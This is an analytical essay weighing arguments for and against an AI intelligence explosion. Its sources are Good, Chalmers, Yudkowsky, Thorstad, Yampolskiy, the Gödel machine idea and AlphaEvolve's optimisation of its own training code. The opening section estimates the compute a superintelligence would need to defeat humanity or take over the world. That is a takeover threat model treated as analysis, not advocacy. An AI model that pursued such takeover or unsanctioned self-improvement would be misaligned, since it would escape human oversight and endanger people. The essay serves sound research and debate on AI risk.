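One version of Cannell's case comes from the discussion of his post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). Suppose the best possible AGI needs 10 chips and 10 kilowatts to match one human brain, and a superintelligence able to defeat humanity must match ten billion brains. The superintelligence would then need 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts. That is about 5,000 times the 20.2 million H100 equivalents sold through 2025, and roughly 30 times the world's average electricity output.

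The multiplication is correct, but the result depends mostly on the figure of ten billion brains. Cannell chose it because he was comparing the AI with all of civilisation, including its computers and other AI systems. He said that taking over the world would probably require less. Another commenter thought that the figure was at least 100,000 times too high and that ten million simulated people would probably be enough. Most people, after all, spend little of their time on research or planning, and they lose a lot of effort coordinating with one another.

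| Brains per superintelligence | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 100 terawatts |
| 10 million | 100 million | 100 gigawatts |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt |
| 1 | 10 | 10 kilowatts |

The third row describes something close to an existing data centre. The largest one that Epoch AI tracks, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. So the same assumptions about efficiency can make superintelligence look impossible for decades or possible now, depending on how many brains it is assumed to equal.

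The power figure is also doubtful. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell had estimated that a brain-sized AI would need 1 kilowatt or less, a tenth of what he assumed in the multiplication. He expected better chips and software to eventually cut this to about 10 watts. At that level, ten billion of these AIs would need 100 gigawatts, which the world could supply.

Other respondents accept that brains are efficient but deny that this matters much. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the website where the debate took place, said that a superintelligence could simply be a brain the size of a factory. A skull limits the size and power of a human brain, but a company can buy more chips and build another power station. Others compared brains with birds, which may fly more efficiently than aeroplanes but can't carry hundreds of passengers. Cannell agreed that energy would not be a tight constraint on early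 AGI, though he expected it to become a larger share of the cost. The argument about size seems strong, because efficiency per watt determines how much a large mind costs but doesn't limit how large it can be.

One commenter accepted that the brain uses its calculations efficiently and that training an AGI would take at least 10^24 FLOP, but still expected superintelligence within weeks of AGI. By superintelligence he meant a system significantly better than the best people at every relevant intellectual task. He thought the improvement would come mostly from software, since an efficient brain does not rule out better ways of using the same chips. Cannell said he might partly agree, depending on the definition, but expected a single competitive training run to take months. Cannell also thought in 2023 that runs of 10^27 FLOP or more would not be feasible any time soon. Grok 4's training run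 reached half that size two years later, and the New Carlisle data centre could do 10^27 FLOP in under two months even at a third of its full speed. Training runs that last for months are still a reason to doubt a jump within weeks, unless the AI can improve without a new run.

### Above human level

The brain is good evidence that a machine of its size is enough for human-level intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no brain has been superintelligent. Cannell attributes the gap between people and other primates to about ten times more learning computation over a lifetime, which suggests that modest increases can matter a great deal. Nobody knows whether another tenfold increase would have as large an effect.

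Greenblatt estimated the next gap from how quickly AlphaGo Zero improved at Go. He thought it would take about 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human player to one far above the best in the world. Starting from 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime, that gives 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4's training took. But he expects general AI to improve much more slowly around the level of top experts. At the rate he gives, the same gap would take about 40,000 times more compute, or 4 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 80 times Grok 4's total, and the largest training runs would take nearly three years to grow that much at their recent pace of about fivefold a year. Either figure might be wrong by a large factor, since Go is a narrow game and the slower rate is a forecast.

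These totals also assume a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and leave out the compute needed to find it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain design a child inherits, so the compute of a human lifetime covers only the last part of the process. Greenblatt expects developers to start with a much worse algorithm, perhaps one that needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. That would be about 10^27 FLOP, or twice Grok 4's training compute. He thinks somebody will automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

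Byrnes replies that a half-finished version of the brain's algorithm might do only what language models can already do, so developers would have little reason to run it on a big cluster. Another commenter objects that evolution adds one useful change at a time, so the brain may combine about 20 separate ideas. On this view, a system with only some of them could already be an AGI, but one that needs a lot of compute. Neuroscience can't yet settle the question, since Byrnes himself says nobody knows how the cortex works.

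## The argument that a machine can design a better machine

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to keep improving with little extra research once it reaches human level, and Greenblatt expects AI systems to do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. Long before either forecast, I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that machines could take over this work.

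### Good's argument

Good's argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

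Good thought the conclusion followed "unquestionably". He did not state the fourth step, though the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reads it as implicit. Good also did not say how much better each successor would be, how much work it would take to design, how long the work would take, or whether the improvements would shrink. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use economic models to show that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or another input runs short.

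Good's argument also starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, which is a superintelligence by some definitions. An AGI at the level of the median person might be a worse AI researcher than the people who built it. So even if Good was right, he did not show that an AGI could design the first superintelligence.

Good had said a little more about cost three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that creatures in human form existed for only about a million of them. He concluded that building a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard might be the hard part. A machine with a baby's potential intelligence would cost many times more, but a "further small percentage increase in cost" would then be enough for a baby Newton. People would teach this machine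 how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Such a successor could need either more or less hardware in total, and Good didn't say which he expected.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. He first gave a reason why the machine could design something better than itself, and not merely better than people's other designs. People designed the first machine, so it can't be better than the best machine people can design. If it can design a machine better than that, it can design one better than itself.

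Chalmers also covered the step that Good skipped, from human-level AI to AI that surpasses everyone. He argued that this step requires an extendible method, which is a way of building AI that developers can improve to get more intelligent AI. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, but copying a human brain in software is not, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original brain.

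The rest of the argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer. It can then design a machine 10% more intelligent than any its designer could have designed, and that machine can do the same. After 49 such steps, the latest machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. The thesis only has to hold until the series reaches superintelligence.

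Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is still better than the one before, but if the gains keep halving, no machine ever gets more than about 21% above the starting point. Good's first four steps could therefore all be true without an explosion.

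Chalmers thinks the premise is plausible, and that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. As evidence, he cites the relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person, which was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is poor evidence about the fiftieth generation of machines. Second, it equates intelligence with design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right to me about the example, but they leave the premise unsupported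 and do not show that it is false.

Chalmers also restates the argument without relying on general intelligence. A specific skill such as programming could amplify itself, and other abilities would grow with it if they were closely enough related. This is a weaker assumption, but it allows for machines that become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at science or politics. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility, with AI that improves quickly at AI research while its broader abilities lag behind.

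### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem, in which the question is how large the returns are. An AI can use its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, and each of these lets it do more thinking.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Engineers describe a chain reaction by a number k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the Chicago reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the neutrons every tenth of a second. So the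 speed of growth depends on how long each step takes as well as on the return from each step.

| Return on reinvestment | Argument for it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Each equal gain in performance takes many times more computing power | Self-improvement soon dies out |
| Slightly above 1 | The world economy has grown at a roughly steady rate by reinvesting | AI gradually speeds up growth |
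| Far above 1 | Human evolution shows no sign of falling returns | Intelligence explodes |

Yudkowsky argues against the view that equal gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, the second period should have been far longer than the first. Other species should also have nearly caught up with us, because our lineage would have been slowing down. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, so evolution did not need a hundredfold increase in hardware either.

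Natural selection for intelligence might, however, have been much stronger during the later period, once early humans competed mainly by being clever. A thousand times more selection might then have produced only the same improvement as before. Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the probability is 6% and the time is about 875 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had become tiny, evolution would have almost stopped.

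This reply is weaker than it looks, because the formula concerns the reproductive benefit, not the gain in intelligence. Small gains in intelligence could have brought large reproductive benefits, for example if people strongly preferred clever mates. Yudkowsky accepts this, but thinks the fossils show diminishing returns only on a strained reading.

Yudkowsky then compares evolution with self-improvement. Natural selection improved brains from outside, with a method that hardly changed, whereas an AI that improves itself gets better at making improvements. He argues that if steady selection pressure produced steady gains, a self-improving AI should accelerate. Engineers can also plan ahead, which evolution can't. Freely rotating wheels are very rare in nature because the intermediate stages are hard to evolve, but people design them easily.

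I think the hominid evidence somewhat supports the idea that intelligence can grow a lot without much more running compute. It is weaker evidence about the other kinds of compute. For one mutation to spread in Yudkowsky's example, about 440 million animals have to live and die (875 generations of 500,000), although many mutations can spread at once. An AI developer who needed a similar number of trials would need an enormous amount of experiment compute. Foresight should reduce the number, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate by how much. The fossils stop at human level, so we can't use them to judge whether the next improvements are as easy.

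### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on the figures Good left out. Suppose each successor is 10% better than its designer, and a machine that is 10% better does design work 10% faster. The first step takes a year. Each later step takes 5% more work than the one before in one case, and 20% more in the other.

If the work grows by 5%, the second step takes 1.05/1.10 of a year, or about 11.5 months, and each later step is shorter than the one before. If it grows by 20%, the second step takes 1.20/1.10 of a year, or about 13 months, and each later step is longer than the one before.

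| Steps completed | Capability | Time if work grows 5% a step | 10% a step | 20% a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 times | 8 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 25 | 11 times | 15 years | 25 years | 86 years |
| 50 | 117 times | 20 years | 50 years | 842 years |
| 100 | 13,800 times | 22 years | 100 years | 66,000 years |

With 5%, any number of steps takes at most 22 years in total. The formula predicts infinite capability at that point, so it must stop holding earlier. With 20%, the fiftieth step alone takes 71 years. Capability still rises by a similar amount each year, but the yearly percentage gain shrinks towards zero, which most people would call stagnation compared with the 5% case.

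All three columns fit Good's premises. In each, every machine is 10% better than the last and research gets harder, but the columns differ in whether the work grows more slowly or more quickly than the designer's ability to do it. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general version of this condition. They roughly estimate that current AI falls short of it, with a gain in research productivity of about 9% where 15% is needed.

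Whether progress accelerates depends just as much on how much a better machine speeds up the work. If Chalmers is right that a 10% gain in intelligence improves design ability by more than 10%, that gain might make the work go 25% faster. Steps would then get shorter even if each required 20% more work than the last, because each would take 1.20/1.25, or 96%, as long as the one before. If the same gain made the work go only 4% faster, steps would get longer even if each required just 5% more work than the last.

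There may also be a limit to how short a step can get. In the 5% case, steps fall below three months after about 17 years, when capability has grown 17-fold. If developers can't train and test a successor in less than three months, capability grows by 10% every three months from then on, or 46% a year, which is fast but never reaches infinity. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for each step shrinks towards zero.

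### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that AI may reach human level, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four more reasons to doubt it.

The first objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved less than one. Thorstad argues that machines doing AI research would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject rather than the researchers. He says even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

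The evidence for the decline is good, but the last step of the argument doesn't follow. In the 5% case above, the fiftieth round takes about 11 times as much work as the first, but by then the designer is more than 100 times better, so the round takes only about five weeks. The records of past industries show that the work grows. Because researchers in those industries did not improve at this rate, we can't infer from the records whether the work would grow faster than the designer improves.

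Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. New chip factories and power supplies also take time to build. These objections are strong against an intelligence explosion that relies on new hardware, but weaker against one that relies on better software for existing chips, unless experiments are the slow part.

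His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This supports the claim that superintelligence needs much more compute if the software stays the same. But the comparison depends on the scale used, because each fixed gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning.

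Thorstad makes a better case against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who tried to account for the effort each step takes in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's formula divides the effort that goes into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it. To get explosive growth, he assumed that AI becomes easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. He illustrated this with a system whose ability doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with past progress in chips and software. But keeping chips on that trend has taken ever more researchers, which suggests that improving them has become harder.

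I think Thorstad's arguments put the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. But he concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress a little beyond current knowledge. A system modestly better than every human expert would already be a superintelligence by Good's standard, or close to it.

### Newman and the hard intelligence hypothesis

The software engineer Steve Newman accepts that AI could improve itself but doubts that each round of gains would be large enough to produce the next. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, he imagines a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. The research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, so the company can't use the savings to fund ever more research.

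Newman points to other feedback loops that did not lead to explosive growth. Teachers teach future teachers, and better chips run the software that engineers use to design chips. Every such loop has eventually met a limit. These examples suggest that AI will meet a limit too, but they don't show whether that limit is just above human level or far beyond it. Newman thinks a large population of superhuman researchers might set off rapid acceleration within months or years, or might only just keep up with the growing difficulty of the research.

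He was writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, and thought AI did little in AI research beyond routine coding. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI's contribution has since increased, but the tests he suggested are still useful. One compares the pace of AI progress with the growth in research spending. If progress continues only because spending keeps multiplying, that is evidence against an intelligence explosion.

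A related objection is the "hard intelligence hypothesis", which holds that spending more resources on increasing intelligence brings less than proportionate returns, even when intelligence is itself one of the resources. Its supporters expect each generation to take longer than the last and to bring a smaller improvement. A vastly superhuman system would still arrive eventually, but slowly.

The second part of that prediction does not follow from the hypothesis alone. Suppose progress per month is proportional to the square root of intelligence. A machine four times as intelligent then improves twice as fast in absolute terms, so the monthly gains grow, though less than in proportion to intelligence. Ord notes that such growth is faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. For the gains to shrink, more intelligent machines would have to make less progress than their predecessors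 with the same effort, which is a much stronger claim.

### Chiang's objection

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that being intelligent enables a mind to create greater intelligence. In a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*, he sees no reason to think that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350. He also argues that speed is a poor substitute for greater intelligence. He compares running a program as capable as an average programmer at a hundred times human speed for a year to locking an average person in a room for a century with one programming task.

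*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang's essay, objects that people can't attach a second brain to their own, while developers can easily give an AI more computing power and don't need to understand the resulting network for it to work better. This answers Chiang's comparison with people well, but it only supports self-improvement through added compute, not the claim that an AI could design a smarter successor just by thinking.

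*Until Its Time Comes* reports and mostly accepts another of Chiang's arguments, that recursive self-improvement happens in a whole civilisation and not in an individual. People use earlier tools to build better ones, but no single person could have gone through the whole process alone. This counts against a machine that rewrites itself in isolation, but much less against a large community of AI researchers who share their results.

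### Weak arguments on both sides

Both arguments in the exchange over Chiang's essay are weakened by treating IQ points as equal steps. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, and no human population could give a score of 300 a meaning. The reply suggests that a teacher with an IQ of 300 might produce "a 301 IQ student", after which "it's just a matter of iterating 50 times". Even if such scores had a meaning, the fiftieth point might be far harder to gain than the first. Chiang's jump from 300 to 350 has the same fault, since it seems impossible partly because he chose a large step.

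People on both sides also assume the size of the gain and then treat the result as a finding. Good assumes a "small percentage increase in cost", so genius looks cheap once a baby-level machine exists. Research looks like a bad investment with Newman's 3% saving, but a company that saved 30% for the same $5 million would recover its money in 20 months.

It is also a mistake to infer that machines will design better machines quickly just because they can design them. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as experienced by the researchers. Once AIs do the research, the second doubling takes one year, and the essay continues: "Six months - three months - 1.5 months ... Singularity." The times add up to four years only if every doubling takes the same amount of work and no factory or experiment causes a delay. Yudkowsky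 later marked the essay obsolete.

Good predicted what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed. None existed in the following sixty years, so the absence of an intelligence explosion in that time does not show that one is impossible. Sceptics sometimes mistakenly infer that it does. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, objects that an intelligence explosion "has never been observed in practice despite sixty years of concerted effort".

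The current speed of progress doesn't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that more chips and researchers can produce rapid growth without a self-sustaining loop, and that a real loop can begin slowly. In the 5% case of the worked example, capability growth averages about 12% a year over the first eight years. If the work grew by 10% a step instead, capability would grow by 10% a year and never accelerate. With imprecise measurements, it would be hard to tell the two cases apart.

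## Whether a designer must use more compute than what it designs

Good and Chalmers both assumed that a machine could design something more capable than itself. Many people doubt that it could do so without extra computing power, much as an engine can't put out more energy than it takes in. They usually think the designer must simulate its successor, already contain the information in it, search through too many designs to find it, or prove that it will work.

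### Simulation

A designer has to know something about what its design will do, and predicting that exactly can take a lot of compute. For many programs, the quickest known way to find the output is to run the program. Predicting every move of a chess program therefore takes about as much compute as running it, and anyone who could do this could play as well as the program.

Programmers have written chess programs that beat them without having to predict the programs' moves, because they understood why the method would tend to find good moves. Engineers also routinely write software for H100 chips, even though a person doing one calculation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of an H100's work.

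A designer that wants to test its successor by watching it has to run it. The test uses as much computation as the successor would normally use to produce the same behaviour, but the designer doesn't need a machine as fast as the successor's. Any general-purpose computer with enough memory can run any program, even if slowly. If the successor is meant for 1,000 chips, a designer with one chip and enough memory could run it at about a thousandth of its normal speed, so a minute of its behaviour would take about 17 hours.

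### Information

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file s, written K(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s. A file of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A file of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints it can be much shorter than one that contains the whole list.

Suppose a program p takes no input and prints the complete code of a successor s. Then p is itself a program that prints s, so the shortest such program can't be much longer than p:

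K(s) ≤ |p| + c

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and c is a constant that covers translation between programming languages. A designer cut off from the world therefore cannot print a successor that contains much more information, in this sense, than the designer's own code.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists this among the possible limits on self-improvement, along with a related proof by Matt Mahoney. If each program prints the next, anyone can reconstruct generation n from the first program and the number n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million generations add only about 20 bits of information.

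The mathematics is right, but it sets no useful limit on intelligence. K(s) is the length of the shortest description of the successor, and a short program can print a file trillions of times longer than itself. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned without any human games. If its training run were fully repeatable, the original code and a short random seed would determine every parameter of the trained network. The network would therefore contain barely more information than the code, though it played far better than the untrained program.

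The formula also doesn't include running time. A designer might take a year to print a successor that needs only a second to answer questions that would have taken the designer a month.

Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point with an imaginary tournament. A program simulates 10^44 organisms, lets them compete and prints the winner. However impressive the winner is, its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than that of the code for the tournament. A few million random changes to the organisms would raise their complexity, but nobody would expect the changes to make them cleverer.

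The essay accepts one limit. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A program that could do so for all programs up to a certain size would need a complexity of at least about that size. A closed system therefore can't keep solving this problem completely for larger and larger programs. But the limit is so remote that it would also apply to a simulated civilisation far larger than the visible universe.

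The formula matters more for facts about the world. A closed system can't find out how a new chip behaves or what its users want, unless its code already implies the answer. But real designers can take in data. The loss floor in Hoffmann's scaling law is 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits, so a trillion tokens of new text add roughly 2.4 trillion bits. A source of random numbers also adds information, which a designer can use by trying random changes and keeping those that pass a test.

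### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann considered a similar puzzle in his 1949 lectures. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another also seems to need a full description of the other machine, plus rules for building it. This suggests that each generation must be simpler than the last, but living things have descended from much simpler ones.

Von Neumann argued that machines with fewer than some threshold number of parts can only make machines simpler than themselves, while machines above the threshold can make others as complicated as themselves or more so. He thought the threshold was probably in the millions of simple parts, though he had no good estimate.

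*Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that von Neumann thought a self-reproducing machine needs a stored description and a "universal constructor", which can build any machine from a description of it. The constructor can build a larger machine from a longer description without growing itself. To reproduce, the machine builds what its own description specifies, then copies the description into its offspring. Any change in the description passes to later generations.

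*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) proves that a threshold exists in a formal model, where most lines of descent lose some of their ability to reproduce with each generation.

Von Neumann's argument is a good reply to the claim that a builder must be more complicated than what it builds. It is weaker evidence about AI, because he was counting parts, not measuring intelligence. Something also has to write the description of the better machine, which a constructor that can only follow descriptions can't do. Yampolskiy notes that nobody knows how intelligent a system has to be to start improving itself.

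### Search

A designer that can't work out a good design can try many. If one design in N works and the designer picks blindly, it needs about N trials, and N quickly becomes enormous. There are about 10^90 different programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Yudkowsky rejects a pessimistic view in which the results of a search grow only as the logarithm of the work. His reasons include the fossil evidence on human evolution. Under that view, using base-2 logarithms, a million units of work would bring a gain of about 20. Adding that gain to the next round's work would raise the next result by only about 0.00003, so self-improvement would stop almost at once.

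Evolution is still the extreme case of an expensive search. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it took, counting only what animals' nervous systems did:

1. The average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed about 10^4 FLOP per second.
2. About 10^21 of these animals were alive at any time, so together they performed about 10^25 FLOP per second.
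3. This went on for about a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
4. The total is therefore about 10^41 FLOP.

All the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 160 billion years to do that much, more than ten times the age of the universe. Sempere (2022) argues in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that the figure may be too low, because a computer repeating the process would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) suggest a lower figure of 1.79 × 10^40 in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The difference hardly matters here, since either total is far too large to compute.

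Cotra meant the number as an upper bound on the compute needed to develop such AI, and human engineers have used far less. On Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation, a million researchers thinking for thirty years would perform about 10^30 FLOP. Every AI chip sold through 2025, running at full speed for a year, would perform about another 6 × 10^29. Both figures are generous for AI research up to that date, but evolution's total is about 60 billion times their sum.

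Evolution was wasteful partly because it was not directed at intelligence. Most of the 10^41 FLOP went to keeping worms alive. Evolution also tested whole animals and left no record of why a variant failed. Engineers can test one part at a time, try ideas on small models and reuse what others have found.

Designers also have mathematical shortcuts. When developers train a neural network, they use a single calculation to find which way to adjust every parameter. Training on a text, including this calculation, takes only about three times as much compute as running the model on it. Testing each parameter separately would take a trillion runs for a trillion-parameter model.

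The comparison is slightly unfair to evolution, because the engineers were born with brains that evolution had already designed. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that the evolution estimate treats finding the initial structure and learning method as most of the work, while an estimate based on one human lifetime attributes most of it to learning. But an AGI would start with even more than the engineers, since it would have its own code and the published research. It would not have to repeat the billion years of evolution, though it might still need many trial runs.

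### Proof

A designer could avoid trial and error if it could prove that a change was an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that works this way. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and its utility, meaning the reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

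The proof searcher produces possible rewrites of the machine's code, together with attempted proofs that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone would allow the search to continue, so a proof also has to show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available choice, given the axioms and the utility function.

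The machine doesn't have to simulate its successor in full. Schmidhuber's example is a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. It may be easy to prove that the change is worth the small amount of time it takes, without calculating exactly how much reward either version would earn.

Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. Listing every possible proof in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's design instead tests short programs that generate proofs, and divides the time among them in proportion to their prior probabilities. If a program has probability P and would take f steps to produce the proof, the whole search takes on the order of f/P steps.

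Suppose there are ten possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long. Its probability P is then 10^-20. If the program needs a million steps, the search may take about 10^26 steps, and each extra instruction makes the search ten times longer. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal because 1/P stays the same as the problems get harder, but a constant of 10^20 still makes the search impractical. The machine can improve its own searcher, but first it has to find a proof that the improvement helps.

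Some good rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove. Schmidhuber thinks this isn't a concern, because people couldn't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong for AI research, where developers adopt most changes because they did well in experiments. The axioms can include probabilities and observations, so the machine can learn from experiments too, but it still has to prove that acting on them raises its expected utility.

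The Gödel machine is therefore a good argument that self-improvement involves no logical contradiction, but poor evidence that it would take little compute. The compute needed to find a proof also has little to do with the compute needed to run the successor. A machine might quickly prove that one change halves its running time, then search for a very long time for a proof that another saves 1%.

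### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet proven recursively self-improving software possible, and he collected many reasons why it might fail. Several of these reasons are true but rule out less than they seem to.

| Proposed limit | What it rules out | How a designer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on computation | Endless growth with finite matter and energy | Present machines are far below the limits |
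| Rice's theorem | A general test that can tell from any program's code how it will behave | Choose designs that it knows how to test |
| Löb's theorem | A consistent set of axioms that proves its own reliability | Rely on tests as well as proofs |
| Self-modelling | A complete running model of a system within its own memory | Study and change one part at a time |
| The "Munchausen obstacle" | Self-improvement by a system that must understand itself but is too complex to do so | Use methods, such as training, that don't require full understanding |

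He also attempts a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem but can rewrite itself into a program that can. The rewriting would then be part of a solution, so the first program could solve the problem after all. He concludes, informally, that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as that agent.

The argument uses "can solve" in two senses. A program may be unable to solve a problem today but able to solve it after a year of rewriting itself. The proof is correct if "can solve" includes what the program could do after that year, but it doesn't show how much faster the rewritten program will be on the next problem. Confusing the two senses would also imply that nobody can learn anything new. Yudkowsky mocks a similar argument in *Complexity and Intelligence*, joking that it would make Einstein's mother a great physicist.

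Yampolskiy also suggests that intelligence may be conserved like energy, in which case creating more of it would be like building a perpetual motion machine. He gives no evidence for this, whereas physicists have good evidence that energy is conserved.

His practical objections are better. Small errors could build up unnoticed from one generation to the next. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of introducing a hidden fatal error, only about 36% of projects would get through 50 rewrites without one. Good tests are also lacking above human level, though this is less of an obstacle in fields where checking an answer is easier than finding it, such as mathematics and much of programming.

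Another of Yampolskiy's examples shows how self-improvement can stall. A program that speeds up other programs can also work on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop getting faster. It would do the same work in less time but have no new ways to speed up programs. A system that also gets better at finding improvements could go further, and he concedes that there is probably plenty of room for improvement before any fundamental limit.

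### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improved some of the code used to train its own underlying models. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and a database stores the results. The models receive some of the earlier attempts and their scores before proposing the next changes.

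AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by finding a better rule for dividing large multiplications into smaller pieces. The routine ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The optimisation took days, whereas engineers had previously needed months. AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine used to run a language model by 32%, and found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

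AlphaEvolve's search was much more directed than evolution's. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used millions of samples from its language models, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands. But each test could take a lot of compute. Novikov and colleagues say that using about 100 compute-hours to test one candidate is feasible. They don't give the total compute for the Gemini result.

A rough calculation suggests that such a search could easily save more compute than it uses. For a training run as large as Grok 4's, a 1% saving is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.4 million hours on an H100 at full speed. Testing 5,000 candidates for 100 hours each would take 500,000 hours, about a third of that. Testing a multiplication routine probably takes far less than 100 hours, and developers can reuse the improvement in later training runs.

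People still did part of the design work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. This also fits the information argument, because the tests people write provide outside information.

The gains to AI training were small as well. Genewein and colleagues report that progress in algorithms cuts the compute for a training run to roughly a third each year. Matching one year of that progress would take about 110 successive reductions of 1%. But they also say that this progress has come largely from many small changes. Novikov and colleagues themselves call the gains moderate and say that each round of the feedback loop takes months. AlphaEvolve made training more efficient, which is different from designing a more intelligent Gemini.

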